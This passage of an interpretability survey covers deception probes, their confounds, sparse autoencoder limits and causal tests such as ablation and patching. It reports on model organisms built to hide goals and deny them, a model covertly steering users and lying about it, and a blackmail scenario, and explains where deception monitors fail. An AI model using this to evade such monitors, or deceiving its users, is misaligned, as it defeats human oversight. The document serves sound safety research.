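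*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows how much a flexible probe can memorise. Han, Kim and Jeon trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's final answer from activations recorded before it started reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 0.300 for the smallest probe to 0.959 for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. On held-out examples, no probe scored above 0.193, compared with 0.176 for guessing.

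Good selectivity shows that a probe hasn't simply memorised words, but the probe may still have found a different pattern from the one the labels mark. For example, a probe that tracks whether the city and country in a statement match would pass this test easily and still fail on negated statements.

### New topics, formats and prompts

Testing a probe on kinds of text absent from its training data is a better way to catch such mistakes. Prompts seem to affect a probe's performance most. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the instructions a model gets before the conversation starts) explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The layer and the rest of the training data matter much less.

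von Klinski and colleagues examined one way in which prompts can mislead a probe. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked factual questions that the models answer correctly as ordinary assistants. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. This is debatable, since an actor isn't lying, but a user can be misled either way.

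At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then ruled this out by placing both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

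These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe rates the false answer as more truthful in more than half of the pairs of one true and one false answer.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and translations, plain and negated, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
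| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chat answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second row is one of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The fifth is closely related to the detector that identified sleeper agents with an AUROC of over 99%, but here it barely beats chance, even with separate prompts. Almost all the older probes got the obedience test backwards. They were trained on models that usually obey when they are being truthful, so the probes could identify false answers by detecting rule-breaking.

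The new probe's training data adds questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is more impressive, because its training data didn't include these characters. But there are probably other confounds that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, a Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

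More varied training data can help a good deal. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on many writing styles had average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, in two sizes of Gemma 3.

When a probe fails on new data, either the activations lack the information or the probe uses the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how to tell which by training a fresh probe on half of the new data and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds, the activations contained the information and the original probe used the wrong direction.

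### What the text alone can explain

A probe might pass all these tests and still detect only what any careful reader of the text would notice. *AgentDecept* is an unusually clear example, because Gemini wrote the deceptive transcripts but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed them afterwards. The AUROC of 0.979 can't reflect access to Gemini's thoughts, since the probe used none of Gemini's activations. A probe on Gemini itself might do equally well just by detecting what is evident in the text.

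One control is to compare the probe with a separate classifier that reads only the text. In SHADE-Arena, the best text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.977 and the best probe had 0.987, so the text contained most of what was needed to rank the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe's detection rate for hidden-task steps was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor running on Kimi K3, another large open model.

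However, the text monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt, and the agent's activations can carry information from it. That extra information may explain some of the probe's advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because the probe also had to distinguish the steps of the hidden task from earlier steps in the same run, which followed the same prompt.

Text is even less help when two models say the same thing and only one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although one of them has it. The visible transcripts didn't show which model was lying, but the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording can't explain this result, although some other difference between the models might.

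An experiment with a single model gives some evidence that the probe wasn't merely recognising a topic from the model's fine-tuning. When the system prompt says that the user is a business customer and they ask about renting computer chips, the model steers them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users, it behaves like the original model, so the same denials are true. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate, and flagged only 2% of the true denials to free users. A probe that merely recognised the topic should have flagged both.

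Even so, the probes did no better here than a much simpler method, which is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "No" and "Yes", without letting it answer. Across the eight model organisms, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Whatever the probe detects, much the same information already affects how likely the model is to say "No" or "Yes" when asked.

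### Networks with random weights

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows how much of a probe's success depends on what the network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe using 300 sentences from film reviews beat chance at predicting sentiment, even though it read activations from a version of BERT with random weights. In such a network, the word "awful" affects the activations in roughly the same way wherever it appears. Averaging the activations over the sentence preserves some of that effect, so a probe can learn to associate it with bad reviews.

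Méloux and colleagues turned this into a significance test. They train the same probe on the real network and on B random versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the real one. With the 20 random networks used here, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real network has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level.

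In a larger version of the experiment with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline. The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained model's starting list of numbers for each token, which already contains some geography. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random versions, so it had clearly learned more about where places are than those starting numbers contain.

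Passing this test shows that training made a property easier to read from the activations, but not what that property is. Failing it doesn't rule out such an effect, because a test with only 20 random networks can easily miss a modest one. The result can also depend on the layer tested, since the advantage over random networks in the film-review experiment grew in the later layers. To correct for testing BERT's twelve layers separately, a researcher would need at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

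### Task format

Even when a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, it may be detecting the format of a text rather than its content, because models learn a lot about both. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, looked for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for some observations) in Qwen3-14B, using 250 problems for each kind. Each kind of problem came from a different dataset. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

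A probe trained to identify the dataset was necessarily also 100% accurate, because the two sets of labels are the same. The datasets differ in subject matter and wording, and the abductive problems have two answer options while the others have four. The probe could have used any of these differences.

Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted the part of each activation that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the answer. Accuracy on what remained fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the original separation was entirely due to format.

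This conclusion goes too far, because accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probe was detecting reasoning or format. Suppose the model had a perfect marker for deduction, equal to 1 on deductive problems and 0 on all others. The dataset predicts this marker exactly, so subtracting everything the dataset predicts removes the marker too. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy is no evidence for distinct kinds of reasoning when each kind comes from its own dataset. To settle the question, someone would have to write problems of all three kinds in the same format and on the same subjects.

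### The words a model is about to write

The activation just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to produce that word. This confounds any attempt to use a probe to read a decision or belief while the model is writing. When a probe predicts a model's final answer halfway through its reasoning, the model may have already chosen that answer, or it may just be about to mention it.

Han and colleagues separated these possibilities with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They chose cases where the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one but later answered correctly, and took the activations at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared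 with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The probe identified the final answer only 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39.3% at four tokens before and 85.7% at one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens afterwards. A researcher who tested only the last position before the answer might have concluded from the 85.7% figure that the model had reached a decision.

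The second probe might have failed because it was too weak to find the final answer. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe found it 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% of the time at a tenth of that strength. So the probe would probably have detected a fairly strong signal of this form, but the model might represent its answer in some other way.

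Other models and tasks can give the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B worked on a standard multiple-choice exam benchmark, a probe could read both the final answer and the next option mentioned, but the final answer was much easier to read. The probe could identify it even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. We would expect this if the probe was reading the model's answer rather than computing the correct answer itself.

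The model, the task, the type of probe and the positions all changed between these experiments, so nobody yet knows which change reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by running both models on both tasks with the same method. On the puzzles, some probes for the next candidate failed to learn even their training examples. A probe that doesn't train properly is no evidence about what the activations contain, so the researchers drew no conclusion from those runs.

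## How much of an activation is left unexplained

A probe can identify the word a model is about to write without revealing anything about the rest of the activation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct the whole activation, and researchers usually score them by variance explained. An SAE that scores 80% may have found much less or much more than 80% of what the model was thinking.

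### What the score measures

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula. If h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖² means squaring each number in a list and adding up the results. The top of the fraction is the mean squared reconstruction error, and the bottom is the total variance of the activations. If the total variance is 100 and the mean squared error is 20, the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

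Probe accuracy measures how well one label can be predicted from an activation, not how much of the activation is explained. A probe could classify every statement correctly using a direction that accounts for a thousandth of the variance.

Researchers can also score a reconstruction by putting it into the running model in place of the original activation and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. People often report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers compared with a cruder replacement, such as setting the activation to zero (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*).

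Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and rises to 10 with zeros. The reconstruction avoids 7.8 of the 8 points of increase, so it recovers 97.5% of the loss. This score is high partly because zeros are such a bad replacement. The remaining rise of 0.2 still means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 18% on (geometric) average, which is a large change for a language model.

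### An example with two numbers

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 9.75 or −9.75, the second is 2.24 or −2.24, and all four combinations are equally common, so the variances are about 95 and 5. The model answers "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" if it is negative. The first number does not affect the answer.

| What the reading keeps | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Accuracy at predicting the answer |
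|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | 5 | 95% | 50% |
| The second number | 95 | 5% | 100% |

The first reading looks excellent but is useless for predicting what the model will do. The second captures everything that affects the answer, even though it leaves 95% of the variance unexplained.

The unexplained share of an activation doesn't measure how many thoughts a reading missed or how important they were. An unexplained 5% could be noise, a few hundred faint concepts, or the one number that determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

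Testing the loss would catch the mistake here, because putting the first reading into the model would destroy information the model needs to answer. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide the omission of a concept that rarely matters. If a concept matters on only one token in 100,000, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. That increase is too small to notice, even if the missing concept is the model's intention to mislead its user.

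### When one direction holds almost all the variance

Real models can resemble the two-number example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is massive activations, a few numbers that become enormous at a few token positions. They draw the model's attention mechanism to those positions, and their values can be mostly independent of the input. Removing the weights that produce them can badly damage the model, but we learn little about a text's content from rebuilding them.

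If w is the share of the variance along this direction, then

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the variance they leave unexplained is in the other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, those directions hold only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE misses 33.0% of that, or about 0.04% of the total, so it still explains 99.96% of the variance overall.

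Across the models, SAEs of this kind left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Dropping the first token of each text is a simple remedy in some models. It cuts the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen. Some published SAEs have a milder form of the problem. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained share of the variance outside the direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

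Massive activations also distort judgements about which features matter. Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when each one is removed from the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

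The two-number example shows how this can happen. An SAE can rebuild the activation (9.75, 2.24) by adding 4.875 × (1, 1), 4.875 × (1, −1) and 2.24 × (0, 1). The second numbers in the first two features cancel out. If a researcher removes the (1, 1) feature, the second number drops from 2.24 to about −2.6, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". That feature looks crucial, although it only helped rebuild the first number, which doesn't affect the answer. Another run could rebuild the first number from a different set of features.

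Penalizing the size of the features' activity discourages this kind of cancellation. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly identical reconstruction errors even when there is much stronger evidence that one has found real features.

A second solution is to remove the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and then add the direction back. For Qwen, this cut the error outside the direction by 33.9%, which would leave about 22% unexplained instead of 33%. For the other models tested, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%. So correcting the measurement makes the important features much more reproducible, but leaves most of the missing variance unexplained.

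### What SAEs leave out

There is no single current figure for how much SAEs miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the SAEs Templeton and colleagues trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues report about 85% for a small Gemma 2 model. These numbers are hard to compare, since a dominant direction could raise either one. The survey also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, including the unexplained variance and the share of the influence on an output that passes through the SAE's errors when someone traces how the model computed it.

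Engels and colleagues ran about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models through published SAEs, then subtracted each reconstruction from the original to get the error, which is the part the SAE left unexplained. Using only weighted sums of the numbers in each activation, they could predict about half of this error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The same method predicted the size of the error better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation.

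Features missing from the dictionary could explain some of this. A missing feature is a direction, so the error it causes should lie along that direction, and a weighted sum can pick it out. This part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew and presumably learned more of the missing features.

The part that weighted sums couldn't predict, however, stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew in the middle layers of two Gemma models, provided the number of features active at once was fixed. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, no dictionary will be large enough to explain an activation completely. In some other layers this part did shrink a little, so the extrapolation is uncertain.

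This remainder contains something that later layers use, though nobody knows what it is. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, both the remainder and the predictable part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. An SAE trained only on the remainder left about 59% of it unexplained, and its features were less interpretable than those of an SAE trained on the predictable part. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but barely changed the remainder.

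Some concepts may have curved representations that take many straight directions to approximate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that larger dictionaries can approximate a curve more and more closely, so curved representations don't by themselves set a permanent lower limit on the error. Imperfect training could also account for some of the error.

The SAE's error is a function of the activation, and we can predict part of it from the activation without knowing which concepts the SAE missed. Predicting the error's size is more immediately useful, because a researcher can then find the tokens where a reading is least complete.

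### Whether the explained part is meaningful

An SAE might rebuild 80% of an activation from directions the model doesn't use. This is hard to check on real activations because nobody has a list of the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

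When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. This is expected, because training rewards a low average error and a rarely active direction contributes little to that average.

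When every direction was equally common, the best type of SAE found 99.9% of them. The other types still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them came close to only three of the 3,200 directions. So SAEs can find the directions under the right conditions, but variance explained doesn't show whether they have.

The researchers then used real activations, mostly from Gemma 2. They compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions, in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept the dictionary's directions close to random ones. The restricted versions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 for how easily a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The two did about equally well when the researchers used the features to edit what the model recalled about something, with the restricted versions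 scoring 0.73 and ordinary SAEs 0.72.

In one respect this comparison is too harsh. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted SAEs could therefore still learn a good deal, and the tests look weak because the restriction barely changed their results.

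The same problem appears when the model itself is random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated it too. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance.

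Like the film-review probe, an SAE can detect "awful" even in a random network, and a language model can then describe the resulting feature correctly. But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average description score is insufficient evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

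Other tests separate SAEs on trained models from those on random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that SAEs on a trained Pythia model clearly beat those on a random one on most tests that use labelled data, but only slightly on automated descriptions. Part of that advantage comes from the activations themselves, since plain probes were also more accurate on the trained model (94% against 84%).

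### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features alone. They then tested whether adding this method to several ordinary ones would improve results for a researcher who uses separate validation data to choose the best method for each task.

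With plenty of clean data, adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse. The team had expected them to help when examples were scarce or one class was rare, but found no average improvement there either. SAE probes also did worse than an ordinary probe when many labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they compared SAE probes with a stronger ordinary method.

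Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The test data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capitals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999. Probes using a single SAE feature did much worse, and probes using about 20 features did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new data.

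The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction. On familiar test data it scored only 0.0018 below a probe on the original activations, but on the new data it scored 0.048 below. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent that was useful mainly on the new prompts.

Because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, but it didn't abandon SAEs, which had helped it find flaws in the data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can test on concrete tasks.

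Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect decomposition might not help a probe that uses only a few features, because the dataset's definition of harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that such a large gap is still evidence against SAEs, since harmful intent is something we want to detect.

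Marks's objection seems right about probes that use a few features, but it doesn't explain the result for the full reconstruction. A perfect decomposition would lose nothing, so a probe on its reconstruction should do as well as one on the original activation. To test more fairly whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, another commenter in the exchange with Marks suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a label that people chose.

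### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even an SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly could describe the activations in the wrong terms. An SAE learns directions that summarise the activations efficiently, and later layers may use different ones.

Suppose a model sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. One dictionary represents each object with two features, one for its colour and one for its shape. Another has a single feature for each of the four combinations. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but SAE training rewards having fewer features active, so it selects the second dictionary. A researcher would then find a "blue square" feature and might conclude that the model thinks in terms of blue squares, even though no later layer reads the combination as a unit.

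Activations can also vary in ways that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose ten units in a layer work together to compute the square of a number, and the next layer reads a single weighted sum of the ten. Then only one direction in this ten-dimensional space matters. The units still vary along the other directions because each one switches on at a different point, and an SAE needs features that capture this variation to score well. Some of those features may look interpretable, since they respond to particular ranges of the number.

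The critics who make this argument want methods that take account of what the model does next. One option is to train the dictionary to preserve the model's later computation as well as the activation, and another is to decompose the model's weights. One objection to decomposing weights is that we can't learn from them alone what a computation is about. We might see from a classifier's weights exactly how it separates A from B, but we can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, which requires running it on real examples.

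*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for more optimism. Several parts of a language model, including its final scoring step, read the residual stream through weighted sums. If one of these parts detects whether a text is about France by computing w·h, where h is the activation and w is the part's weights, then two activations that give the same result can differ only at right angles to w. The information it uses about France therefore has to lie along the same direction in every context.

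They support this with a small network trained on modular division (division with remainders). When they replaced its final weighted sum with a more flexible network, it still reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In some runs, the familiar linear structure still appeared and the probe succeeded.

This is a good reason to look for directions, but it depends on the assumption that the model reads a feature through a weighted sum. Even if it does, an SAE may not find the feature's direction, and the model may not read every direction an SAE finds. In the example of the coloured shapes, "blue" has its own direction, but SAE training still favours "blue square".

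A more modest defence of SAEs is that they sort activations into groups that suggest hypotheses. Marks says he always saw them this way, and that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. This seems reasonable for investigating a strange answer, where a researcher can test each hypothesis. Approximate interpretability is much less useful for showing that a model contains nothing dangerous, because that requires a complete list of what the model contains.

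### When a reading shows no deception

If an SAE reading of a model's activations contains no feature related to deception, the SAE's dictionary may not include one. The artificial experiment suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and a model's intention to deceive its user is presumably rare in the text used to train an SAE. The choice of training text makes a difference. When the DeepMind team trained its SAEs further on chat conversations, the gap between single-feature probes and the ordinary probe for harmful requests shrank by about half.

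An SAE may also have a deception feature that doesn't appear in the reading. A common type of SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, often a few dozen, and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps 64, a deception feature that ranks 65th is left out, even though the activation contains it. The feature could instead appear under another name, if whoever labelled it saw only examples from crime novels.

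A J-lens can show only words in the model's vocabulary, and a verbalizer may have learned to describe the subject of a text and leave out what the model intends to do about it.

The more often a deception feature appears when the model is deceiving someone, the more its absence should reassure us. Suppose 1% of runs are deceptive and the feature never appears in honest ones. If it appears in 90% of the deceptive runs, its absence lowers the chance of deception from 1% to about 0.1%. If it appears in only 8% of them, its absence lowers the chance only to 0.92%. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could have either detection rate, and measuring the rate requires runs already known to be deceptive.

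## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A deception feature could appear in every deceptive run and no honest one without helping to cause the deception. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the activation while the model is running and watching the output. Inspecting a probe's weights can't replace this test, because the probe may have learned a direction the model doesn't use.

### What a probe's weights point at

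Brain researchers ran into this problem well before language models existed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels. One contains the signal s mixed with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other contains only the disturbance:

mixed channel = s + d

noise channel = d

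The best decoder subtracts the noise channel from the mixed channel, which leaves the signal s. Its weights are therefore 1 for the mixed channel and −1 for the noise channel. The two weights are equal in size, although the noise channel contains no signal.

In one example, the two experimental conditions average 1.5 and −1.5 on one channel, both average 0 on the other, and the disturbances on the two channels are negatively correlated. The best linear decoder gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This weighting is useful because adding the uninformative channel raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. But a surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

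Haufe and colleagues correct linear decoders by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. In this example the weights are (1, 2), and the uninformative channel has a variance of 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30 with the other channel. Its corrected value is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, as it should be. The difference between the two conditions' averages is (3, 0), which is also zero for the uninformative channel. So a probe built from two averages, like the one worked by hand earlier, avoids this error, while a classifier trained for accuracy may not.

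CS 221M's *Probes*, a set of lecture slides, gives an everyday example. Students who pass their final exam tend to have handed in more assignments and earned higher grades, and assignments and grades are correlated. A classifier fitted to these data can imply that Professor X should raise students' grades and have them hand in less work. The difference between the averages for students who pass and students who fail suggests increasing both, which is more sensible but still only a guess about what would help anyone pass.

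The later layers of a language model receive the same disturbances as the probe, so they may also subtract the noise channel. If they do, the model uses that channel, and disabling it would damage the answers. The probe's weights show which channels a good decoder uses, and the corrected weights show which channels carry the signal, but neither set shows which channels the later layers use.

### Ablation, steering and patching

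Most experiments in this area change an activation h along a unit vector v. The component of h along v is v·h. The table shows what each intervention does when v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), which gives a component of 3.

| Intervention | New activation | In the example | New component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Steering, with strength α = 2 | h + αv | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
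| Patching, from a run whose activation h′ has component −1 | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | (2.6, −3.2) | −1 |

Suppose v is a direction for "this is a test", and a model refuses to blackmail Kyle. If ablating v makes the refusals disappear, the model needed something along v to refuse. This conclusion holds only if ablating random directions has much less effect and the model can still do unrelated tasks, as in Harding's erasure test. Even then, the model may have needed a property that merely accompanies suspicion of a test. If ablating v has no effect, the model may not use v, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

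Steering adds a direction to the model's activations instead of removing one. A researcher might take a model that blackmails Kyle, add v, and find that it now refuses. This shows that later layers respond to v at that strength, but not that v caused the refusal in the original run. If adding v has no effect, it could be because v was added too weakly or at the wrong layer, or because later layers respond only when several directions change together.

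Patching copies a value that the model produced in another run, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how large a change to make. If copying the component along v from a run with an obvious test into a run with a realistic scenario produces a refusal, the difference along v between the two runs was enough to change the answer. If it doesn't, other directions may have preserved the original answer. Copying the whole activation also replaces those directions, but the result is much less informative about which part mattered.

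### Probes that fit the quiet directions

A probe can fail these tests even when the model has a usable direction for the property. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one such failure to how researchers fit probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. They describe each activation by its components along directions that vary independently of one another. The weight the probe gives to one of these directions is

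weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so λ = 0.

Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and a covariance of 1 with the target. Along a second direction, they have a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on the two directions are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points mostly along the second. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.24 and 0.01.

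Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They patched the activation's component along the probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's, for example from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved. It didn't move with the unpenalised probe, whose mean squared error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the outcomes of interventions reduced it to 6.4. The square roots of these errors are about 3.7, 2.7 and 2.5 decades, so even the best direction controls the birth year only loosely.

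Testing on held-out data would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. It would not have exposed the one in a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process, because the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate there than the penalised one. Yet steering along the unpenalised probe had almost no effect.

Probes trained with the penalty still need the causal test. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties, picked the one whose probe worked best under intervention, and measured that probe's success on the same data they had used to pick it. They explain why unpenalised probes go wrong, but their argument doesn't guarantee that penalised ones find what the model uses. It also covers only probes that predict quantities, while most truth and deception probes give a yes or no.

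### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, an early and influential ablation study, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find another that predicts the same label. So they trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

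Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
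| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The model evidently relied on parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part-of-speech labels again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that they had mostly removed the information they intended to. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the activations, but removing them did not reduce accuracy.

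This is a clear example of information that is decodable but unused, though only for the case where BERT can see the words it is predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.52, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for removing random directions. So BERT probably did make a little use of phrase boundaries then. As Elazar and colleagues suggest, earlier layers could also have used the boundaries more heavily and left the results in a different form.

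Ablation becomes hard to interpret when a property is spread over many directions. To remove the grammatical relations between words, "Amnesic Probing" had to take out 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations. The model's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12.3%.

### A truth probe in Gemma

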